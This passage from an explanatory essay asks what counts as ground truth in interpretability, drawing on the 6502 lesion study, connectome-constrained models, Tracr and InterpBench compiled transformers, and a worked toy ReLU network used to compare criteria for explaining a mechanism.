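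A lesion can stop only one game even when the transistor's function isn't specific to that game. Suppose a transistor serves only the exclusive-or instruction, which applies XOR to each pair of corresponding bits in two bytes, and only one of the three games uses this instruction before its first frame. If the transistor is stuck, only that game fails, and the transistor is counted among the 186 that stopped a single game.

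Suppose a programmer rewrites the first game without the exclusive-or instruction. Taking the OR of two bytes and subtracting their AND gives the same result. For 1100 and 1010, the OR is 1110 (14) and the AND is 1000 (8). The difference is 0110 (6), which has a 1 in the two places where the original numbers differ. The rewritten game could look the same to the player, but it would no longer depend on the transistor, so the same lesion on the same chip would have a different result.

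| Claim about the transistor | Original program | Rewritten program |
|---|---|---|
| It is part of the circuit for exclusive-or | True | True |
| The game needs it to start | True | False |

The first claim is about the processor, and the second is about the processor running a particular program. Jonas and Kording used lesions to test claims of the second kind, but they judged the results against a description of the processor, which is the same for every game. This mismatch explains much of why the results looked so unhelpful. Communications of the ACM reported that the researchers had not found a single transistor that defined an individual game. They could not have found one, because the differences between games such as Donkey Kong and Pitfall are in the programs on their cartridges.

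Jonas and Kording acknowledge that lesions would have been far more meaningful if they could have controlled exactly what code the processor ran, for instance by making it repeat one mathematical operation. An experimenter could then damage each transistor while the processor did only additions, and compare the results with those for subtractions. Jonas and Kording limited themselves to games because neuroscientists cannot yet make an animal perform a single elementary computation. This makes the comparison with neuroscience fairer, but the study therefore did not test how much someone could learn from the chip by using every experiment it allows.

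It is unclear whether a brain divides into a processor and a program. Coward points out that a computer's designer specifies in advance which behaviour follows from which condition, whereas a brain mostly learns these links. If learning changes the connections between neurons, much of what corresponds to the program is in the wiring. A lesion in such a system might then remove part of one behaviour, so results from the chip may make lesion studies of brains look worse than they are.

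### How others read the result

The press was less cautious than the paper. The cover of the *Economist* described neuroscience's toolkit as "faulty", according to *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017), a commentary published the week after the paper. Jonas and Kording said they had tested the naïve use of the methods on a small range of behaviours, and urged scepticism about generalising from processors to brains. Neurons are noisy, vary far more than transistors and connect to many more neighbours, and evolution does not work like a small team of engineers.

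Neuroscientists who welcomed the study mostly saw it as a concrete example of a familiar worry. Anthony Zador told Science News that researchers can attribute functions to brain areas without understanding how the brain computes. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022), a review of hearing research, calls the study a wake-up call and recommends that tinnitus researchers also test their tools on fully known systems, even trivial ones. It also makes the large claim that this one experiment on a chip changed how researchers evaluate brain scans.

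In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster calls Jonas and Kording's paper controversial and notes that its standard of understanding is that of an electrical engineer, who wants to break the processor into parts. That standard suits a chip that people designed in parts, but it may or may not suit a brain. Jonas and Kording themselves warn that the apparent modularity of brain areas may be an illusion. If it is, a method that cannot find modules in a chip might still be reasonable for brains, but it would have to be tested on a system whose known mechanism is spread out, as the brain's may be.

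Seol argues that if the 6502, with a few thousand transistors, resists interpretation even when it is completely known, the greater complexity of a language model like GPT-3, with about 175 billion parameters, cannot help. But a system's size is a poor guide to how well people understand it. As Coward notes, engineers understand computers with trillions of transistors. The study also used only some of the possible methods, mostly based on correlations and single lesions, and did not include interchange interventions. Seol's more specific diagnosis, that the analysts lacked a theory of which structures perform which roles, fits the evidence better, since the tool that used knowledge of carry chains did find an arithmetic unit.

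### Connectomes without cell properties

Unlike the record of the 6502, most biological wiring diagrams leave out how each part responds to its inputs. John White and colleagues published the connections of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, and researchers have since mapped large parts of the fly's nervous system. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, lists what modellers have to add before simulating such a map: whether each connection excites or inhibits, how strong it is, and how the cells behave. They infer whether a connection excites or inhibits from the chemical they think the neuron releases, and its strength from the number of synapses.

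A neuron with two inputs shows why the missing properties matter. Suppose its activity is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − b), where each input is 0 or 1 and b is a threshold that the connectome does not include. If b is 0.5, the neuron is active when at least one input is on, like an OR gate. If b is 1.5, it is active only when both are on, like an AND gate. These two neurons behave differently, unlike the two readings of the device with three voltage ranges, so one recording with a single input on would distinguish them.

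A study from Andrew Leifer's laboratory found that the worm neurons with the most anatomical connections were mostly different from those with the most functional connections, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. AVEL and AVER, a pair of neurons involved in backward movement, had many connections of both kinds. Sophie Dvali, who worked on the study, suggested that other well-connected cells might be active only in certain contexts or internal states.

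Researchers can sometimes infer the missing properties from the circuit's function. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model with the fly's measured connections and adjusted the unknown properties until the model could detect visual motion. Its predictions agreed with measurements of neural activity from 26 studies. The assumption about the task supplied some of the information that recorded responses supply for the chip. The researchers found that this strategy is more likely to succeed when neurons are sparsely connected.

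*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) examines how far connections alone determine activity. One artificial network, the teacher, represented a nervous system with a known connectome. A second network, the student, had the same connections but different single-neuron properties, such as how easily each neuron becomes active and how steeply it responds. Training the student on the teacher's task was often not enough to reproduce the teacher's activity, because two networks with identical connections could do the same task with different internal dynamics.

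Recording a few of the teacher's neurons and training the student to match them usually removed the ambiguity. The student could then predict the activity of unrecorded neurons well above chance, including in models based on a fly larva's movement circuit and on the adult fly's sense of direction. The number of recordings needed depended on the number of independent patterns in the activity, not the number of neurons. Without the connectome, the same approach failed to predict the activity of unrecorded neurons.

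## Transformers compiled from a known program

Unlike the 6502, the weights of a trained neural network have no designer, so researchers have often checked new methods against circuits that others worked out by hand. Those circuits can be incomplete. A widely used one covers the names task (indirect object identification) in the language model GPT-2 small. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found in *InterpBench* that an interchange intervention on the model's first feed-forward layer changed the answer 99.9% of the time. The hand-made circuit omits this layer because its creators had not studied that part of the model.

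Researchers can instead start with a program and build a network that carries it out. The programmer then seems to know the right answer before anyone analyses the network. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compares interpretability research without such networks to inventing a microscope lens without ever being able to point it at a familiar shape.

### From program to weights

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, receives a sequence of tokens, such as words, letters or numbers. For each position in the sequence, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention layers and feed-forward layers alternate, each reading from these lists and adding to them. Attention layers consist of heads, which carry information from some positions to others, while feed-forward layers work on each position separately.

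*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language designed around the transformer's feed-forward and attention layers. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position without using other positions, like a feed-forward layer. A select-aggregate operation is like an attention head. *Select* marks which positions each position should read from, and *aggregate* averages a variable over the marked positions.

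Tracr is a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a transformer. One of its examples, frac_prevs, calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. The program has three lines:

1. is_x is 1 where the token is x and 0 elsewhere.
2. prevs selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones.
3. frac_prevs is the average of is_x over the positions in prevs.

The compiler first determines which variables depend on which, and what values each can take. It then builds a block of weights for each operation and assigns the blocks to layers. Each variable gets its own dimensions of the residual stream. In this network, the residual stream has 14 dimensions at each position. Twelve describe the input (the token, its position, and a constant), one holds is_x, and one holds frac_prevs.

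On the input x, a, c, x, the network calculates the following:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x, from the first feed-forward layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions the head averages over | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| frac_prevs, from the second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first attention layer and the second feed-forward layer do nothing. They are there only because the architecture alternates the two kinds of layer and starts with attention, while the program needs a feed-forward layer first.

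An analyst can intervene on the network to check that it matches the program. Forcing is_x to 1 at the letter a changes the four shares to 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4, as the program predicts.

### Training more ordinary weights

Most of the weights in a compiled network are zero, and each variable has its own place, which makes the network much tidier than a trained one. A method might do well on compiled networks because of this tidiness, so researchers have looked for ways to make the weights more realistic while keeping the program.

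Lindner and colleagues trained a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions and left the other weights unchanged. Six dimensions were enough for frac_prevs. With eight, the network discarded the dimensions for letters other than x, which the task does not need, and stored the positions in overlapping directions. The input's record of the letter x and the variable is_x, which carry nearly the same information, shared part of the space.

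Gupta and colleagues instead trained new transformers to match compiled ones. Their collection, InterpBench, contains 86 networks. One follows a simplified circuit for the names task and the other 85 follow RASP programs, which the language model GPT-4 generated. The researchers paired each head and feed-forward layer of a compiled network with one in the new network, and left some of the new heads unpaired. Their method, *strict interchange intervention training*, then repeats three steps:

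1. Make the same interchange intervention on a paired component in both networks, and penalise the new network if the outputs differ.
2. Make an interchange intervention on an unpaired component, and penalise the new network if its output changes.
3. Run the new network normally, and penalise wrong answers.

An earlier version of the method lacked the second step. An example adapted from Gupta and colleagues shows why that step matters. A network should calculate 3x + 2, and its output is A + B + C, where A is 3x + 2, B is x and C is −x. Only A has a counterpart in the program. If x is 1, the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. Replacing A with its value from a run with x = 4 changes the output to 14, as it should. But replacing B with its value from the same run changes the output to 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, although B is supposed to be irrelevant.

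#### How well the networks match

Gupta and colleagues evaluated 16 of the program-based networks, which they had trained until both kinds of intervention always gave the right result on validation data. The weights also looked more like those of a normally trained network than the compiled weights did. On one task, a measure of the difference from the normally trained network's weight distribution was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled network.

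They then tried interventions that they had not used in training. One replaces a component's output with its average, and the other replaces it with zero. The table gives the largest share of answers that changed when they intervened on any single component outside the reference circuit:

| Task | Value from another input | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of x so far | 9% | 9% | 43% |
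| Share of opening brackets minus share of closing brackets | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Alternate the capitals in a word | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A simple possible explanation for the second row is that an unpaired component still contributes a constant, even though training stops it from varying in ways that affect the output. If the component always outputs 7 and a later layer subtracts 7, replacing its value with the one from another input has no effect, but setting it to zero changes the result. Gupta and colleagues note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable, but they also say the result may mean their circuits are "not entirely true".

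A harder test replaces everything outside the circuit with its average at once. On the capitals task, the network still gave the right answer 91.5% of the time. On the share of x, it was never within 0.05 of the right answer. It was within 0.25 in 84% of cases, a wide margin for a number between 0 and 1. These results show that a network can match a program perfectly under the interventions used in training and depart from it under others. They don't prove that the reference circuit is wrong, because changing so many components at once can put a network into states it never normally reaches. For the networks they added later, Gupta and colleagues intervened on random groups of unpaired components together, so that one could not take over from another.

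This method doesn't always succeed. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) used it on 30 further programs and kept only the eight networks that passed a reconstruction check. The paper also states that, to its authors' knowledge, there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

### Different programs, the same network

A compiled network may not preserve everything its programmer wrote. For example, three programs can compute 2x + 1 for a whole number x in different ways. The first doubles x and adds 1, the second adds 1, doubles the result and subtracts 1, and the third looks up the answer in a list. Tracr merges consecutive elementwise operations into one, and for variables with a limited set of values it builds a feed-forward layer that acts as a lookup table. All three programs therefore compile to the same table, 0 → 1, 1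 → 3, 2 → 5 and so on. The second program's intermediate value, x + 1, does not appear anywhere in the network.

This affects many of the tasks in InterpBench, such as checking whether each number is prime, taking its cosine, and raising it step by step until it is a multiple of 3. If a programmer writes the prime test as a single elementwise operation, as RASP allows, the compiled network is the same whether the code tries every divisor or consults a list of primes. A method that reported trial division would match the source code of one version but be wrong about the network.

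*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) and *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) work in the opposite direction, from networks to programs. No decompiler could determine from the lookup table alone which of the three programs somebody had written.

With a newer compiler, it is easy to prove that compilation can lose a program's intermediate steps. *Compiling to linear neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small language called Cajal and proves that the compiled neurons give the same results as the source program. Cajal represents "true" as the pair of numbers (1, 0) and "false" as (0, 1), and a function from one truth value to another becomes a two-by-two matrix. The function's outputs for these two pairs determine the whole matrix, so a program that negates its input twice compiles to the same matrix as one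 that returns its input unchanged. The proof therefore guarantees that the neurons compute the program's function, but it doesn't establish which algorithm they use.

The choice of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is partly a convention, like the choice of voltages for 0 and 1. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues could have used another suitable pair of vectors, but some encodings would not work. If "true" were the number 2 and "false" were 5, a function that always answered "true" would have to multiply both 2 and 5 by the same number and get 2 each time, which is impossible.

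#### Steps that the program does not contain

A compiler can also add steps. Tracr's program for sorting numbers calculates each number's target position by counting how many others are smaller. In RASP, this count is a single operation, but the compiled network needs two layers for it. An attention head looks equally at the smaller numbers and at a marker that opens every sequence. If there are *w* smaller numbers, the marker gets a share 1/(1 + *w*) of the head's attention, and the head writes down that share. The next feed-forward layer turns it back into *w*:

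| Number in the list | 3 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller numbers, *w* | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Written by the head, 1/(1 + *w*) | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Written by the feed-forward layer | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The middle value is a real intermediate step that anyone can measure and change, but the program has no name for it.

Compression made the same sorting network depart further from its source. The original compiled network has a separate dimension for each possible target position, and sets one of them to 1 and the rest to 0. The compressed network seemed to store the target position as a single number instead. Lindner and colleagues found that it sorted almost perfectly, but that its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original, where 1 means the same direction. They concluded that the compiler's annotations were no longer an exact ground truth.

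Whether the compressed network still carries out the program depends on how much the program is supposed to specify. Both networks may qualify if it specifies only that the network calculates a target position for each number and moves the number there, but only the original qualifies if it also specifies how the network stores that position. Causal abstraction allows both to qualify, because an alignment map can assign either form of storage to the same variable.

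### Scoring connections and roles

Benchmarks often score something that does not appear in the program. Gupta and colleagues had each method rank the connections between a network's components, and measured how reliably it ranked connections in the reference circuit above those outside it. ACDC, which intervenes on connections one after another, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep, although the two had performed about equally well in earlier tests on hand-made circuits.

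A method can lose marks on such a test for a correct answer. In the compiled network for frac_prevs, a reference circuit drawn from the program has four connections:

| Connection | What it carries | Effect of swapping in a value from another input of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| Input to first feed-forward layer | Which token it is | Changes the answer |
| First feed-forward layer to head | is_x | Changes the answer |
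| Input to head | Positions, for choosing where to look | None |
| Head to output | frac_prevs | Changes the answer |

The third connection never shows an effect because positions are the same in every input of a given length, so swapping them changes nothing even though the head needs them. Suppose a method tests connections by swapping and reports the other three. Its circuit correctly predicts the result of every such swap and describes how information about the letters reaches the output, but the method has found only 75% of the circuit when scored against the program.

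The reference description is also correct. If an analyst sets the third connection to zero, the head can no longer tell positions apart and attends equally to the whole sequence, including the opening marker. On x, a, c, x, it then outputs 2/5 at every position. The reference circuit lists everything the calculation needs, while the shorter circuit lists only the parts through which differences between inputs affect the answer. A scorer cannot fairly mark the shorter circuit wrong without having specified which kind was wanted.

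Scores for connections can also be too high. Someone who reported that the head takes the largest value of is_x, when it takes the average, could still name all four connections and get full marks.

The level of detail in the ground truth is partly a choice. Many methods examine the parts of an attention head separately, distinguishing those that determine which positions it attends to from the part that determines what information it copies. Gupta and colleagues matched only whole heads during training, so a trained network might do the same job through either kind of part. They therefore counted a whole head as found if a method found any part of it. This accepts several mechanisms as equally correct, but only within a head.

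*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tests whether an agent can explain what each component of a circuit does, which connection scores don't measure. For its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, annotators wrote the correct roles by hand from the RASP programs and checked them. Comparing the agent's explanations with these roles can catch the confusion between an average and a maximum, but annotators must recognise correct answers that the program doesn't contain. If an agent said that a head in the compiled sorting network calculates 1/(1 + *w*), an annotator who expected "counts the smaller numbers" would have to know how Tracr builds that count to see that the agent was right.

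### What a failure shows

Compiled networks can still serve as tests despite these difficulties. If a method reports that the head in frac_prevs compares neighbouring letters, it is wrong under any choice of names, encoding or level. A method that misses every valid description of a network has failed on that network, whichever one the researchers chose as their reference. Lindner and colleagues therefore recommend treating such tests as "a minimum bar", and Gupta and colleagues expect methods that fail on their small networks not to give faithful results on large language models.

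Some failures, however, may be due more to the test system than to the method. Methods that estimate a connection's importance from gradients, which measure how much a slight change would affect the output, did worse than ACDC on InterpBench. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because the networks had been trained to match the program so exactly. But one of these methods, which averages over several steps, did about as well as ACDC. Lindner and colleagues also point out that a method might rely on features that trained networks have and compiled ones lack.

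### Accepting equivalent descriptions

Researchers can avoid penalising correct answers by scoring predictions instead of names. They would use each description to predict the effects of interventions not used to find it, and accept every description whose predictions are correct. Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, tried something similar with two RASP programs for one rule, "the previous token is a and the current token is b". One applies the rule directly to the two tokens. The other first checks separately whether the previous token is a and whether the current one is b. The compiled networks agree on all 98 outputs for sequences of up to four tokens.

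Lžičař looked at four intermediate steps in these networks. At each one, the compiler uses a known pair of directions in the residual stream, and removing them changes the output in a particular way. The test was how well varying the strength of a candidate pair of directions could account for that change on sequences left out of the fitting. An error of 0 is perfect:

| Intermediate step | Compiler's directions | Best wrong variable | Best of 500 random pairs |
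|---|---|---|---|
| Direct program: previous token | 0 | 0.691 | 0.057 |
| Separate checks: previous token | 0 | 0.691 | 0.030 |
| Separate checks: current token is b | 0 | 0.674 | 0.058 |
| Separate checks: previous token is a | 0 | 0.691 | 0.009 |

The zeros are unsurprising, because the change to be explained came from removing those same directions. In the remaining columns, other variables from the program did badly, but a few random pairs did nearly as well as the right one. When Lžičař let the two directions in a pair mix freely, the test no longer distinguished the compiler's pair from random ones at three of the four steps. At the final output, all 500 random pairs tied with it. Researchers who score descriptions by prediction therefore still have to specify the interventions in advance, and their choice affects how many descriptions they will accept.

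Sun and Toneva's definition of equivalence suggests another rule, which accepts a finding if it has exactly the same implementations as the reference program. This rule would allow differences in wording, order and storage that no implementation could reveal. But the definition depends on which alignment maps are allowed. If any map is allowed, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues makes almost all algorithms for a task equivalent, and the rule would accept too many findings. Sun and Toneva say that the level at which their method compares interpretations depends entirely on the interventions used to generate the variants.

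Their measure compares networks, so scoring a written finding with it would take some work. A researcher could write the finding as a RASP program, compile it and train variants of it with Gupta and colleagues' method. The researcher could then use the measure to test whether these variants resemble the reference program's variants as closely as they resemble one another. Sun and Toneva's variants had between two and six layers and between 32 and 2,048 dimensions, so the measure can detect a shared program in networks of very different sizes. It also gave plausible results on models that nobody had compiled. On the names task, it averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within two families of language models and 0.13 between them, in line with earlier studies that had found different circuits in the two families.

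Sun and Toneva's four sorting programs were only moderately similar by this measure, so it still would not mark all sorting methods as the same answer. A researcher who wanted to accept any method that sorts would have to choose a threshold or define the groups beforehand. The programs also need checking. As Sun and Toneva describe it, one of them sorts ten numbers and checks that the differences between neighbours are all equal. A list of ten 3s would pass, because every difference is 0, but it doesn't contain each number from 1 to 10.

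## What a method must recover to have found the mechanism

Researchers who test a method need a rule for deciding when it has found the mechanism, and they have proposed at least eight. The hand-built ReLU network that compares input 1 with 2 and input 3 with 4 is a convenient place to try them out, because anyone can work out what it does with a pencil. Suppose four analysts study this network and report the following:

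- **List of weights:** all 36 weights, of which 24 are not zero.
- **Even count:** "it checks whether the number of ones is even".
- **Correct pairing:** "it compares 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, then compares the results".
- **Rival pairing:** "it compares 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, then compares the results".

The first three are true. The rival pairing is false unless analysts may redescribe the hidden units with the help of the inputs.

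### The same outputs

All four analysts predict the right output on each of the sixteen inputs, so a rule that checks only outputs accepts all four findings, including the false one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* uses such a rule for circuits. It defines a circuit's error as the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network disagree, and calls a circuit perfect if its error is zero.

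Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show how little the outputs reveal about the inside of even a very simple network. Their networks multiply the input by one matrix of weights, W₁, to get the hidden values, and multiply those by a second matrix, W₂, to get the output. Take any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ with QW₁ and replace W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output stays the same, because

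W₂Q⁻¹QW₁ = W₂W₁,

but the hidden values change. In one example, a network had to place items in a hierarchy. Braun and colleagues chose weights that made the items' hidden values form the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved the task.

### The same effects of interventions

Under the theory of causal abstraction, a finding must also predict what happens when someone changes the inside of the network. Suppose an analyst forces the first comparison to 0, which means "inputs 1 and 2 differ". The analyst does this by holding h₁ at 1 and h₂ at 0, the values these units have when the first pair is 1, 0.

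The answer now depends only on inputs 3 and 4. If they match, the second row of units is 1, 0, 1, 0, the sum before the last ReLU is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the network's answer is no. If they differ, the second row is 0, 0, 1, 1, the sum is −1.98, and the answer is yes.

| Inputs | Damaged network | List of weights | Even count | Correct pairing | Rival pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
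| 0100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1010 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0011 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct out of all 16 | | 16 | 8 | 16 | 8 |

The analyst who reported an even count describes no comparison that could be forced. For the column, we assume that this analyst expects the damage to make no difference, which is right only when inputs 1 and 2 differ. The analyst with the rival pairing thinks the first comparison is between inputs 1 and 3, and so expects the answer to depend on inputs 2 and 4. Both analysts' predictions are no more accurate than chance.

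The result depends on the kind of damage. Silencing h₁ and h₂ by setting them to 0 would force the comparison to 1, because both units are 0 whenever the first pair matches. The answer would still depend only on inputs 3 and 4, but it would be yes when they match.

A defender of the rival pairing could object that the analyst forced the wrong thing. If analysts may use any translation, forcing the real comparison to 0 corresponds to setting the rival's first comparison to a₂ + a₃ in arithmetic modulo 2. The rival's second comparison is 1 + a₂ + a₄, so its output is

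1 + (a₂ + a₃) + (1 + a₂ + a₄) = a₃ + a₄,

which is right on all sixteen inputs. The damage test therefore rejects the rival only if the experimenters have agreed beforehand which mappings they will allow. Even a restriction to linear maps is not always enough, as parasite features show.

### Every state, and the right place

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests a stricter rule, which it attributes to causal abstraction. An explanation should account for every state of the network and leave out a component only if there is a causal reason to do so.

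Applied literally, the first half of this rule rejects the correct pairing, because no two-valued comparison can represent every value someone could force on h₁ and h₂. Of the four findings, only the list of weights passes. The second half is more useful. The correct pairing leaves out the second row of hidden units, and the analyst can justify this by showing that those units only combine the results of the two comparisons.

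A finding must also include the location of each step in the system, but a correct location is easy to mistake for an explanation. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined biologists studying a transistor radio by removing its parts one at a time. One of them finds a wire whose loss stops the music and traces it to a long extendable object, which the field names the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory then finds a graphite object that also seems essential, and shows that some radios play without the extendable one. The two groups argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which object the radio needs.

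Each group has found a part that is necessary under some conditions, but neither knows what its part does. The parts are presumably two aerials for different wavebands. Jonas and Kording likewise call localising functions only an early step towards understanding.

### Repairing and replacing parts

The cell biologist Lazebnik asked whether biologists could repair his own broken radio, which had about a hundred components, once they had catalogued every component, every connection and the effect of every removal. Sometimes they could. For example, if a part that is red in working radios is black and smells of burnt paint, they can swap it for a red one. But some components are tunable, and a bad setting does not show in a component's appearance or connections. To fix such a fault, Lazebnik thought, biologists would need a standard, quantitative language like the one engineers have, in which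 the diagram gives the key parameters of each part and familiar modules are easy to recognise.

Jonas and Kording added a replacement test to the repair test. Under the replacement test, people understand a brain region when they can describe its inputs, its outputs and how it transforms one into the other well enough to replace it with a synthetic component.

A small fault in the ReLU network shows what repair can and cannot test. Suppose the weight from input 2 to h₁ changes from −1 to 0, so that h₁ is simply input 1. When inputs 1 and 2 are both 1, h₁ is 1 instead of 0, and the network treats the two inputs as different. It gives the wrong answer on 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111 and the right answer on the other twelve four-bit inputs.

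Someone who knows the correct pairing will suspect the comparison of inputs 1 and 2 and can ignore the weights that serve the other pair. The rival pairing doesn't narrow the search, because the errors involve one input from each of its comparisons. But a technician with the original list of weights can also repair the network by finding the number that has changed and restoring it, without knowing what the weight does. Similarly, a technician can replace the burnt component in Lazebnik's example just by matching its colour.

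Replacement has a different weakness, which is that someone who knew only that the network checks for an even count could replace the whole network with a parity checker. Replacing just the first comparison requires knowing the correct pairing and the code that the rest of the network takes as input. Suppose the new part sends 1 to the next row when the pair matches and 0 when it differs. It compares the pair correctly, but the original units send 0, 0 for a match, so the modified network would be wrong on all sixteen inputs.

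### A shorter description than the wiring

An analyst could use the list of 36 weights to predict every output and the effect of every intervention, but few people would say that copying out the list explained anything. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, concluded that meaningful understanding has to be compact, at least for the kinds of understanding people have managed so far. Under a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Researchers can read all of them and still be unable to say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

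*Evaluating Explanations* reaches a similar verdict on the *straightforward explanation*, a record of every value that a network calculates on a given input. The record is accurate, causal and falsifiable, but it treats each input separately and doesn't unify them. This makes it almost useless as an explanation, yet it meets all the conditions for a mechanistic explanation in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025): an explanation must concern the network itself, refer to real entities, trace the causal process from end to end and be falsifiable.

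Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, borrows an explanation of why length matters from the philosopher Henk de Regt. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. In the damage test, anyone who knows the correct pairing can see at once that forcing the first comparison will make inputs 1 and 2 irrelevant. The analyst with the list of weights gets the same sixteen answers, but has to calculate them and then notice the pattern.

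Brevity by itself rewards the wrong finding. "It checks for an even count" is shorter than the correct pairing and leaves out every step.

Some systems may also have no short description. Lillicrap and Kording contrast tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can never lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well, and a network that plays it well may have to be as complicated as the game. They report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that even the compressed versions were not readable. If a network has no compact description, a complete account of its mechanism will be long. It would be odd to call the account false for that reason, so compactness is better treated as a test of understanding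 than of truth.

Lillicrap and Kording propose instead to describe how a network came about, through its architecture, its learning rule and the goal of its training. These fit on a few pages and help engineers build new networks. But the same description covers every network that the recipe could produce. On 0s and 1s, a network that pairs 1 with 2 and one that pairs 1 with 3 solve the same task, so it may be impossible to tell from the recipe which of them a particular training run has produced. The recipe also depends on the training data, which are far from compact. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether an account of vision would have to include all of ImageNet. It suggests that shorter descriptions of the trained network itself may still be possible, since only certain sets of weights do well on real images and these may share a few essential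 properties.

### New inputs and further learning

Geiger and colleagues want a good explanation to predict what a system will do in cases nobody has observed, including after further training. Their example is a child who can judge whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If the child does this by working out the relation in each pair and then comparing the two, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also be able to judge pairs of arrows. A failure would suggest that the original test had not measured the general skill.

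The ReLU network accepts any numbers, so we can test the four findings in a similar way. On the input 0, 1, 0, 2, both pairs differ and the network outputs yes.

| Finding | Prediction for 0, 1, 0, 2 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| List of weights | Yes | Yes |
| Even count | No, since there is a single 1 | No |
| Correct pairing | Yes, since both pairs differ | Yes |
| Rival pairing | No, since 1 and 3 match but 2 and 4 differ | No |

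This test needs no access to the inside of the network. It also rules out the translation that let the rival pass the damage test. That translation flips both comparisons whenever inputs 2 and 3 differ, as they do here. The real comparisons are 0 and 0, so the flip gives 1 and 1, but the rival's comparisons are 1 and 0.

But even the correct pairing fails on some inputs. If d₁ and d₂ are the sizes of the differences within the two pairs, the sum before the last ReLU is

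|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂).

When both pairs differ, the sum should be zero or less, so that the network outputs yes. This holds unless one difference is more than 199 times the other. For the input 0, 199, 0, 1, the sum is exactly 0 and the output is yes. For 0, 200, 0, 1, the sum is 0.01 and the output is no, although both pairs still differ. Only the list of weights predicts this error. If the sole criterion were predicting the output correctly for every possible input, the list would rank above the best short explanation.

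Another test is to retrain only the last four weights so that the network answers a new question. Someone who knows the correct pairing has reason to expect that the network could learn "do inputs 3 and 4 match?". It could, because setting the last weights to 0, 0, 0 and 1 makes the output the difference between inputs 3 and 4. Someone who believed the rival pairing would likewise expect the network to be able to learn "do inputs 1 and 3 match?". No choice of last weights can achieve that, because the hidden units are all 0 on both 0000 and 1100.

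Geiger and colleagues cite work on larger networks in which finding a model's internal variables helped researchers predict how it would handle changed versions of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers might receive the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

A model can predict a system's behavior well without capturing what produces it. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a transformer that learned from simulated orbits and could predict the movements of planets, but did not uncover the laws behind them. The article compares this with epicycles, the circles upon circles that astronomers used to make predictions for a thousand years.

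### The designer's account

A final rule is to compare a method's findings with the designer's account of the system. Jonas and Kording judged their methods this way, and benchmarks of compiled transformers similarly compare findings with a source program. But a designer's account can omit things the system does, such as the 6502's undocumented instructions, or include steps that the compiler removed.

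The right answer also depends on what the designer wanted. Geiger and colleagues built the ReLU network to compare pairs, so the correct pairing matches their account. A manufacturer of memory chips might have ordered a circuit with the same three comparisons to check whether the number of ones is even. For that designer, the even count would be the right answer, and the correct pairing would be a detail of construction.

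The following table scores the four findings on all of these rules, assuming that analysts may group hidden units but not redescribe them.

| Criterion | List of weights | Even count | Correct pairing | Rival pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs on the sixteen inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right effects of forcing the first comparison | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Covers every state that someone could force | Yes | No | No | No |
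| Locates the comparisons | No, it lists every part alike | No | Yes, if the analyst names the units | No |
| Guides a repair of the first comparison | Yes, by copying | No | Yes | No |
| Shorter than the wiring | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right answer on 0, 1, 0, 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Right about retraining the last weights | Yes, by calculation | No prediction | Yes | No |
| Agrees with the designer | More detailed | Only if the designer wanted parity | Yes | No |

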